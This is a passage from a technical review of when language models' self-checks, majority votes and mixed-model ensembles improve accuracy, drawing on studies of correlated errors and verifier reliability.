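The outside programs probably helped GPT-4 mainly by calculating reliably. The plan checker used only the rules and the plan, which were both in GPT-4's prompt, so a model that follows the rules accurately enough can check the plan itself. But a model that doesn't know an obscure fact can't work it out by rereading its answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that checking helped most on logic puzzles and mathematics and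 least where the answer depended on knowledge. The claim that only outside information can help is therefore too strong for puzzles, but plausible for factual questions.

### How selective a check has to be

Suppose the correct answer to a question has a share $p$ of the samples and the leading wrong answer has a share $q$. A checker gives each sample one verdict, accepting correct solutions at a rate $t$ and solutions with the leading wrong answer at a rate $f$. A program then discards the rejected samples and counts the rest. Out of $N$ samples, about $Npt$ correct ones and $Nqf$ with the leading wrong answer remain. With enough samples, the correct answer beats its main rival when

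$$pt > qf, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{t}{f} > \frac{q}{p}$$

In the last group of the 100-question test, $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, so $t/f$ has to exceed $q/p \approx 1.67$, the same threshold as for a vote weighted by scores. If $t = 0.9$, a checker with $f = 0.5$ succeeds because $pt = 0.27$ is greater than $qf = 0.25$, but one with $f = 0.6$ fails because $qf$ rises to 0.30.

A poor check can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose the correct answer leads by 50% to 40%, but the checker accepts 70% of correct solutions and 90% of wrong ones. The wrong answer then wins by 36% to 35% of the original votes. This can happen when the wrong solutions look more convincing. On graph colouring, GPT-4's acceptance rate for correct answers was about 0.65 times its rate for wrong ones, so a correct answer would have needed more than one and a half times its rival's votes to stay ahead after checking.

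With few samples, even a fairly good checker can overturn a correct majority by chance. Suppose three samples are correct and two share a wrong answer, and the checker accepts 60% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The wrong answer then wins about 15% of the time if the program breaks ties at random, and about 6% if ties go to the original majority.

### Why overall accuracy is misleading

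A checker's ability to correct the majority depends on its pair of rates on questions where the majority is wrong. A checker can have good overall rates and still be useless on those questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each. On 80 questions, nine of the ten samples are correct. On the other 20, three are correct and five share a wrong answer.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Ratio |
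|---|---|---|---|
| 80 questions with a correct majority | 95% | 10% | 9.5 |
| 20 questions with a wrong majority | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
| All 100 questions | 94% | 55% | 1.7 |

This checker gives the right verdict on 83% of the samples, and its overall ratio of 1.72 is just above the 1.67 it needs to correct the 20 questions with a wrong majority. But its ratio on those questions alone is 1, so it corrects none of them. Most of its right verdicts are approvals of correct solutions to questions that the vote already gets right.

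Results from Zhao and colleagues give a rough estimate of how often thorough self-checks correct a vote. On LiveBench Reasoning, a vote over 200 answers missed 65 questions. Checking got 22 more questions right than voting did, so it corrected at least 22 of those 65. By the same reasoning, it corrected at least 17 of 82 on LiveBench Math, 7 of 40 on MATH and 4 of 11 on AIME. Gemini 1.5 Pro's checks therefore sometimes succeeded where its votes failed.

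### Three ways to combine votes and scores

When repeated checks have given each solution a score, a program can weight the votes by score, pick the highest-scoring solution, or discard solutions below a cut-off and count the votes of the rest.

On AIME Problem 11, where only one of Gemini's 200 solutions was correct, the result depends on the selection rule. The correct solution, 601, scored 0.98. The 124 solutions that gave the answer 1 scored at most 0.36 each, so their total could be as high as 44.6. A weighted vote would rank 601 above 1 only if those 124 scores averaged less than 0.008. The highest-score rule returns 601, because no other solution scored above 0.76. A filter with a cut-off of 0.8 also returns 601. With a cut-off of 0.5, at least one solution answering 6 and one answering 0 would also pass, so 601 could at best tie.

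A filter or a highest-score rule can succeed here because each score averages 50 verdicts. A correct solution that passes 98% of its checks is only 2.7 times as likely to pass any single check as a wrong one that passes 36%. With only one check per solution, that ratio would have to be 124. Over 50 checks, however, the wrong solution will almost never score as high as the correct one.

The highest-score rule is riskier when scores are noisy and the pool contains many wrong solutions, because a single mistakenly high score can decide the result. If 1 in 100 wrong solutions is persuasive enough to get a near-perfect score, a pool with 199 wrong solutions contains at least one such solution 86% of the time. A weighted vote is less sensitive to it because the solution's score is only one term in a sum.

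The rule also wastes information when the correct answer is fairly common and each solution gets few checks. With one verdict per solution, all accepted solutions tie for the highest score, so the program picks one at random. In the earlier example with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.5$, suppose the remaining 20% of samples are other wrong answers that the checker also accepts half the time. A random accepted solution is then correct only 44% of the time, whereas choosing the answer with the most accepted solutions is correct almost every time if the pool is large enough.

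Choosing the answer with the highest score therefore works better when correct solutions are rare and the checks are thorough. A weighted vote suits noisy checks that take little compute, on questions where the correct answer gets nearly as many votes as the leading one. Since a system can't detect which kind of question it has been given, developers have to choose the rule by testing on separate questions with known answers.

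### When a check is only another vote

A model may check a solution by solving the problem again and accepting the solution only if the two answers match. If it gives the correct answer at a rate $p$ and the leading wrong answer at a rate $q$, both when solving and when checking, then the accepted shares of all samples are $p^2$ and $q^2$. With $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.5$, these are 0.09 and 0.25, so the ratio of the leading wrong answer to the correct one rises from 1.7 to 2.8. A check of this kind can never correct a wrong majority, however many samples it examines.

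Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. The checkers tended to write their own solution for comparison, and they accepted fewer correct solutions as problems got harder. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, the checker's own solution contained a mistake.

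*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested solving again more directly, with six open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered questions it had previously gotten wrong, without seeing its first answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. Hiding the first answer prevents the model from simply agreeing with it, but does not make the second attempt independent of the model's usual mistakes.

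### Whether models overlook their own mistakes

Jin and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence of shared failure. Each model judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which had written them. The analysis controlled for how lenient each checker was and how hard each solver's errors were to spot. Every model was still more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A checker that would accept half of another model's errors would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own. With $t = 0.9$, this lowers $t/f$ from 1.8 to between 1.3 and 1.0.

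These were fairly small models, and medical images may be an especially bad case. Checking whether a scan shows a fracture takes mostly the same skill as finding one, while checking an equation can be much easier than solving it. In a comparison by Jin and colleagues, five of the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical questions than on general ones.

Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern for text problems. They measured the benefit of a checker as the accuracy of accepted solutions minus the accuracy of all solutions. The benefit was smallest when models checked their own work and largest when the checker came from a different model family. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions were more similar to their own. This measure compares checking with a single answer, so we can't use it to determine whether any of these checkers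 would have beaten a vote.

Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own work in these tests, perhaps because they had already checked it while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of those by DeepSeek's distilled models, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If so, most of the remaining errors may be ones the model cannot recognise.

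A stronger solver's errors can also be harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used problems that every model sometimes got wrong, so the gap was not simply due to the solvers failing on different problems. Weak models contradicted themselves or made arithmetic slips, while strong ones tended to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. At a catch rate of 17%, the checker accepts 83% of wrong solutions, so $t/f$ can't exceed about 1.2 even if it accepts every correct one. Such a check could correct a wrong majority only when the vote was close.

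A high rate of false acceptance does not prove that solver and checker share a weakness. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) notes that a careless checker approves many errors without sharing any bias with the solver, and that a much stronger solver's errors can be too subtle for an unrelated checker. Jin and colleagues' design deals with both problems, so its results are better evidence than a simple comparison of acceptance rates.

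### Errors that a model can correct in someone else's text

Sometimes a model has the knowledge to correct an error but doesn't use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished response, then let the model continue. The "blind spot" is the proportion by which accuracy falls when the error appears in the model's own response:

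$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's response}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

One fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 55.6% of the time after an error in a user's message but only 36.3% after the same error in its own response, a relative drop, or blind spot, of 35%. The average blind spot across 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and reasoning models had little or none. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary instruction datasets contain almost no examples of writers noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

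This problem arises when a model continues its own text. A separate check largely avoids it by presenting the solution as something to judge, so the problem is weak evidence against self-verification. Tsui also inserted the errors, and the models may never have made them on their own.

Models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of their own errors when the text was moved into a user's message. This is a lower bound on the share they knew enough to fix, because they might have found more if the prompt had asked for a careful check. But it suggests that presenting an error as someone else's work helps a model catch only a small part of what it would otherwise miss.

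### What repeating a check cannot fix

Repeated checks help only with errors that a checker sometimes catches. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, analysed a system that returns a solution only if it passes $k$ checks in a row. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a particular wrong solution passes one check. If this chance varies between solutions, the share of wrong solutions that pass all $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$. Each check removes the errors that are easy to catch, so those left for later checks are mostly ones that fool the checker.

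In one of Han's simulations, half of the solutions are correct and always pass each check, while wrong ones pass 30% of the time on average. If every wrong solution had the same 30% chance, 99.8% of the solutions that passed five checks would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong solution, the share falls to 95.3%.

If a share $b$ of wrong solutions always passes, no number of checks can raise $t/f$ above $1/b$. Checks can therefore overcome a 5-to-3 lead for the wrong answer only if $b$ is below 60%, and the 124-to-1 lead on Problem 11 only if $b$ is below 0.8%. Repeating a useful check can also do harm. If too few correct solutions pass almost every check, a long series of checks eventually removes correct solutions faster than wrong ones.

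These results are theoretical and use simulated data, but they show that the correlation is the quantity to measure. Two verdicts on each wrong solution are enough to estimate it, provided the solutions are the solver's own mistakes. If the correlation is high, adding a different kind of check would help more than repeating the same kind.

### Checking only where solutions diverge

One such check concentrates on the first point of disagreement between solutions. AgentAuditor, the method that Yang and colleagues developed for groups of AI agents, works as follows:

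1. It splits each solution into short steps and merges equivalent steps into a tree. Solutions share a path until they disagree, and then the path branches.
2. At each branch, a model called the auditor sees the steps leading up to it, the next few steps on each side, and how many agents took each side.
3. The auditor chooses the better-supported side, and the process continues along it until one answer remains.

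The auditor doesn't have to solve the whole problem. In one example, it rejected one branch for applying the quantities for one size of pizza to another size, and a second branch for adding a person who wasn't in the question.

Yang and colleagues reported results separately for questions where the majority was right and questions where it was wrong but at least one agent was right. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers in each group.

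| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, majority wrong | AMC, majority right | AMC, majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge comparing whole solutions | 89.6 | 6.7 | 83.3 | 72.7 |
| Model solving the problem again | 76.9 | 34.7 | 75.0 | 3.6 |
| AgentAuditor | 97.3 | 65.4 | 91.7 | 81.8 |

On GSM8K, the ordinary judge lost 10.4% of the questions in the first group and gained 6.7% in the second. It would beat voting only if the second group were more than one and a half times as large as the first, while AgentAuditor would beat voting if the second group were 4.2% as large. Across four benchmarks, AgentAuditor scored 1.0 to 5.7 points higher than voting, although its lead on GSM8K fell to less than one point with Qwen2.5-7B, which already got about 93% right.

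However, this is not pure self-verification, because Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on branches that they had labelled using correct answers, though it usually came from the same model family as the agents. They balanced the training examples so that the auditor could not succeed just by following the majority. The 65.4% therefore shows what a model can do after this training, and an untrained model might do much worse. The method also can't help when every solution contains the same mistake, because the tree then has no branch at that point.

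Jin and colleagues tried a similar idea without training. Their method, MirageCheck, has the model answer again and turns any disagreement into a narrow question about the image. The model answers that question without seeing either earlier answer, and the result decides between them. The false acceptance rate was 14.6 percentage points lower than with the best method that only hid the original answer. In a preliminary version, the check rejected 23.9% of wrongly accepted answers but also 12.1% of correct ones. That multiplies $t/f$ by only about 1.16, so the check would rarely overturn a clear majority.

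### Measuring the overlap directly

To settle how far checks and votes fail on the same questions, researchers would need to measure $t$ and $f$ on questions that voting gets wrong. They could draw solutions and checks from one model, as in the proposed budget experiment, but keep only the questions where the majority is wrong and some samples are right. For each question, they could compare $t/f$ for the leading wrong answer with $q/p$. If $t/f$ was usually lower than $q/p$, outside help would be necessary in practice. If it was often higher, self-checks could raise accuracy above the limit of voting.

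A second comparison would show whether shared weaknesses are the cause. The same model would check wrong solutions by other models of similar ability, and those models would check its solutions. As in the medical study, the analysis could then separate a particular tendency to accept its own errors from general leniency and from errors that are hard for any checker to catch. Running the experiment on both puzzles and factual questions would test whether the result depends on how much easier checking is than solving.

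To estimate the share of correctable questions to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 385 questions where the majority answer is wrong but at least one sample is correct. If a fifth of a benchmark's questions met this condition, they would need to start with roughly 1,900 questions.

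## Whether different prompts or models make better voters

Varying the prompt or model might prevent a wrong majority that a check would otherwise have to overturn after the vote. If a model's samples agree on the same wrong answer, another prompt may lead it to a different solution, and another model may not make that mistake at all. Unlike a new prompt, a second model also brings in knowledge from outside the first.

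Suppose equal numbers of votes come from $J$ prompts or models, and voter $j$ gives answer $a$ with probability $p_j(a)$. As votes accumulate, the share for each answer approaches the average

$$\bar{p}(a) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_j(a)$$

and the answer with the highest average wins. Suppose two prompts each give the right answer 40% of the time, but one gives the wrong answer X 50% of the time and the other gives Y 50% of the time. Either prompt alone loses a large vote. Together they give the right answer 40% of the time and X and Y 25% each, so the right answer wins. If both prompts favoured X, mixing them would change nothing.

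Mixing can also do harm, because the added voters are often weaker. Suppose the original prompt gives the right answer 50% of the time and a particular wrong answer 40% of the time, while a weaker prompt gives them 20% and 50% of the time. Mixing the two equally gives 35% and 45%, so the wrong answer becomes the most common. Mixing helps only if the benefit of having voters that make different mistakes outweighs the loss of accuracy.

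### Four prompts on olympiad problems

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) tested different prompts in AIMO 3, a competition with 50 problems at International Mathematical Olympiad level. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem at temperature 1, and could run Python code in every set-up. The original prompt asked it to explore, plan and verify. Three others told it to start with small cases, to work backwards from the constraints, or to classify the problem and recall standard techniques.

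| Eight voters per problem | Problems solved | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt only | 39.3 | 21 |
| 5 original, 1 of each other prompt | 40 | 1 |
| 3 original, 2 small cases, 2 backwards, 1 classify | 40 | 1 |
| 2 of each prompt | 38 | 1 |
| Small cases only | 37 | 1 |
| Backwards only | 39 | 1 |
| Classify only | 36 | 1 |
| Original prompt, smaller gpt-oss-20b | 31.0 | 3 |

The scores show no clear trend, although Nitarach concludes that more diversity made the results worse. The three mixes average 39.3, the same as the original prompt. Identical runs of the original prompt solved between 34 and 42 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.7, so a single run would have to differ from their mean by about 3.5 problems to be distinguishable from noise. A large gain from these prompts is therefore unlikely, but detecting a gain or loss of one problem would take about 45 runs of each set-up.

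The other prompts were probably weaker voters. The four prompts solved an average of 37.8 problems when used alone, and the equal mix solved 38. Nitarach also tried the equal mix at temperature 0.5, where samples vary less and using different prompts should help more. The mix solved 36 problems, compared with 38 for the original prompt, again with one run each.

The choice of model mattered much more. With the same number of votes, gpt-oss-20b solved 8.3 fewer problems than gpt-oss-120b. Giving the smaller model 32 votes lowered its score to 26, because the competition's time limit left less time for each attempt. Nitarach ran the models separately, so these results don't show whether combining their votes would have helped.

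### An estimate that depends only on the number of votes

Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at temperature 1 already makes errors independent, which leaves different prompts nothing to improve. The evidence is an estimate of the correlation between attempts at the same problem. If $v$ of $N$ votes are correct and $\hat{p} = v/N$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\rho} = \frac{\dfrac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat{p}^2}{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}$$

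The first term in the numerator is the share of pairs in which both attempts are correct, and $\hat{p}^2$ is the share expected if the attempts were independent. The estimate was negative in all 19 cases where Nitarach could compute it, across four models.

It could not have been anything else, because the same votes supply both terms. Substituting $v = N\hat{p}$ turns the numerator into $-\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/(N-1)$, so

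$$\hat{\rho} = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

whenever a problem has at least one correct and one incorrect vote. With eight votes the estimate is −0.143 whether two are correct or six, and eight coin tosses that included both heads and tails would give the same value. The reported values of −0.167, −0.143, −0.100 and −0.067 are what the formula gives for 7, 8, 11 and 16 votes. They contain no information about the models.

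Nitarach also suggests that wrong answers scatter across many values, but the estimate cannot show this either, since it uses only whether each answer was correct. Althoubi found some clustering even on AIME. On benchmarks with open-ended answers, reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers to 43–65% of the number without it.

Samples from one prompt are independent for a fixed question, but voting over many samples still fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. A different prompt helps if it changes which answer is most common, which it may well do. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini's winning answer changed between runs, whose prompts could differ, in 40% of cases on GPQA and 82% on AIME. Close votes also change by chance, so the prompts may explain only part of this.

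### The gap to pass@20

The competition's hosts estimated that gpt-oss-120b had a pass@20 of about 45.5 problems out of 50, with a 95% interval of 43 to 48. Nitarach's best run solved 42, and the paper attributes the gap to selection loss. However, 20 attempts are more likely to include a correct answer than eight, so part of the gap may come from the extra attempts. The hosts' estimate is also for the private problem set, which may not be the set used for the other scores.

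In the other direction, the score of 42 was the best of 21 runs and partly luck. The average run scored 6.2 problems below the hosts' figure. A proper measurement of selection loss would need to check how often the correct answer was among the same eight attempts that voted. A large loss would also be evidence against the claim that wrong answers scatter.

### Mistakes that different models share

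Different models often make the same mistakes, even though, unlike different prompts to one model, they can vary in training data and design. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results for 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford. When two models on HELM both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%.

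Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors. More accurate models also did, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. This makes mixing models harder, because the most accurate models are the most worth including. Some of the agreement may come from wrong options that almost any model would choose, or from mistakes in the answer key.

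Different models may still share wrong answers less often than repeated samples from one model do. When two samples from Qwen3-8B were both wrong on a ten-option question, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, or 75% with reasoning on. The 42% figure for pairs of models also comes mostly from ten-option questions, but it was measured on models other than Qwen3-8B.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measures these two kinds of similarity separately in 15 small models that made rough numerical estimates. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers' deviations from their own average were almost uncorrelated (−0.010 to 0.032). But the average errors of two different models had a correlation of about 0.65 across questions, using measures that limit the effect of extreme cases, so combining these models would leave much of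 their error in place.

Choosing models from different families reduces the correlation, but this may not be worth much. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. If the models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept the same false claim at a rate of

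$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal values and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The rate at which both models accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A weaker partner can easily cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. By the formula, two models that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.36, jointly accept 9.8% of them. If a model that accepts 26% replaces one of them and the correlation falls to 0.26, the joint rate is still 9.8%.

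### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, or about 19 fewer correct answers. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

Manrique and colleagues attribute the loss to correlated errors, since models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Unequal accuracy probably contributed too. The models' scores ranged from 0.577 to 0.905 and averaged about 0.75, and the vote scored higher than 11 of the 15 models but lower than the top four. A vote among those four might have done better. Someone who did not know which models were best would still have done better by voting than by picking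 one at random.

The 98.4% is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it appears. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions. A better selection rule also might not recover all the missing answers. Of the five questions that every model missed, one depended on a document that was not in the prompt, another was ambiguous, and a third concerned a disputed legal doctrine.

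### Questions that every model gets wrong

A vote among models cannot return a correct answer that none of them gave. If $\beta$ is the share of questions on which every model is wrong, any rule that returns one of their answers has an accuracy of at most $1-\beta$. This limit applies to routers, which choose a model for each question, but not to methods that rewrite the answers. Pass@k, the corresponding limit for a single model, does not apply to rewriting either.

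Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured this rate for 67 models from 21 providers. All of them failed on the same 17 of 330 questions from MATH-500, or 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). The limit was therefore 94.8%, and the best single model scored 83.6%, so combining models could add at most 11.2 points.

The 5.2% may overstate the share of questions the models could not solve. The best score of 83.6% is surprisingly low, since Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, got 85% of MATH questions right with one answer in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The questions were not exactly the same, but automatic grading may also have marked some correct answers wrong. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

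Researchers often use the correlation between pairs of models to judge whether combining them will help. But Chen shows that, with three or more models, pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail on the same question. The table gives an example with models A, B and C and four equally common types of question.

| Type of question | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
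| 1 | A, B, C | none |
| 2 | A | A, B |
| 3 | B | A, C |
| 4 | C | B, C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all three models fail together on 25% of the questions in group 1 and on none in group 2. If the wrong answers agree, a vote scores 75% in group 1 and only 25% in group 2, although group 2 has the higher limit. A vote can therefore do badly even when the models rarely all fail on the same question.

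Pairwise correlations become a less accurate guide to how often models all fail together as the number of models grows. A standard statistical model was fitted to these correlations, so its predictions were necessarily right for groups of two. But it predicted that all 67 models would fail on about 2% of the MATH-500 questions, less than half the observed rate. Apparently there are some questions that nearly every model gets wrong, which the correlations do not capture.

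The answer format also changes the rate, because a model can guess correctly on a multiple-choice question. On GPQA-Diamond, at least one of the 52 models answered each of the 130 questions correctly. Chen then removed the options from 79 of the questions and had five language models grade the written answers. This time, 10 of the 79 questions (12.7%) had no correct answer from any model. The limit near 100% on the multiple-choice version therefore partly reflects lucky guesses.

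### When a mixed vote beats its best member

A majority vote among different models rarely beats the best model in the group when people combine models without regard to accuracy. Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the best member in 9.95% of groups on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on TruthfulQA and 0.61% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. In every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member missed.

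For three models, the gain can be calculated exactly. Let $B$ be the accuracy of the best member, $D$ the average rate at which two members are both wrong, and $F$ the rate at which all three are wrong. Counting a vote as correct when at least two members are correct, the gain over the best member is

$$G = (1-B) - (3D - 2F)$$

The term $1-B$ is the best member's error rate, and $3D-2F$ is the vote's. The sum of the three pairwise rates, $3D$, counts a question three times if all three members miss it, so subtracting $2F$ leaves it counted once.

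If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. But if one is right 90% of the time and the other two 75%, the vote is right exactly 90% of the time, so the two weaker models add nothing even though the errors are independent. With typical correlations between errors, the vote would be worse than the best model alone.

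The formula also explains why choosing voters for diversity can be misleading. One diversity measure that Kim tested, the share of questions that two models don't both get right, had a rank correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the group's average error rate, so choosing the most diverse group by this measure mostly means choosing the weakest models. The rate at which pairs of models fail together was more useful. With best and average accuracy held equal, a lower rate went with a larger gain on all three benchmarks, though the link was weak and uncertain on MuSiQue. This link follows partly from the formula itself.

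*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that the most accurate models are the best choice if their errors on yes-or-no questions are independent. For correlated errors, its method adds one model at a time according to how much new information the model's answers provide. On two question-answering datasets and a set of film reviews, this method beat choosing models by accuracy. It needs labelled examples, and it combines answers using the models' error patterns instead of just counting votes.

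Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors without labels. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and used a compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models' responses shared. Pairs that shared less gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The association was modest, averaging −0.22.

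Groups of five models chosen this way gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar accuracy, and slightly more correct ones. The vote gave no answer unless three models agreed, so some of the wrong answers became abstentions. Tieman and Markou compared mixed groups only with one another, so their results help in choosing voters but do not show that a mixed group beats repeated samples from its best member.

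Chen made that comparison with six models whose accuracy on MMLU-Pro ranged from 74% to 86.5%. Combining answers from three different models scored 2.7 points higher on average than combining three samples from the best one. The gain ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across the 60 ways of splitting the data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more alike, the gain was 2.0 points and not statistically significant. When groups of three came from a wider pool of 15 models, their vote scored an average of 10 points below the group's best member on MMLU-Pro.

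It therefore seems most important that voters have similar accuracy, and next that they make mistakes on different questions. Unequal weights can partly compensate for a gap in accuracy. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026) found that equal weights worked for models with similar accuracy and complementary strengths, while a pair with a wide gap in accuracy gained only when one model had a small weight, between 1/12 and 1/6.
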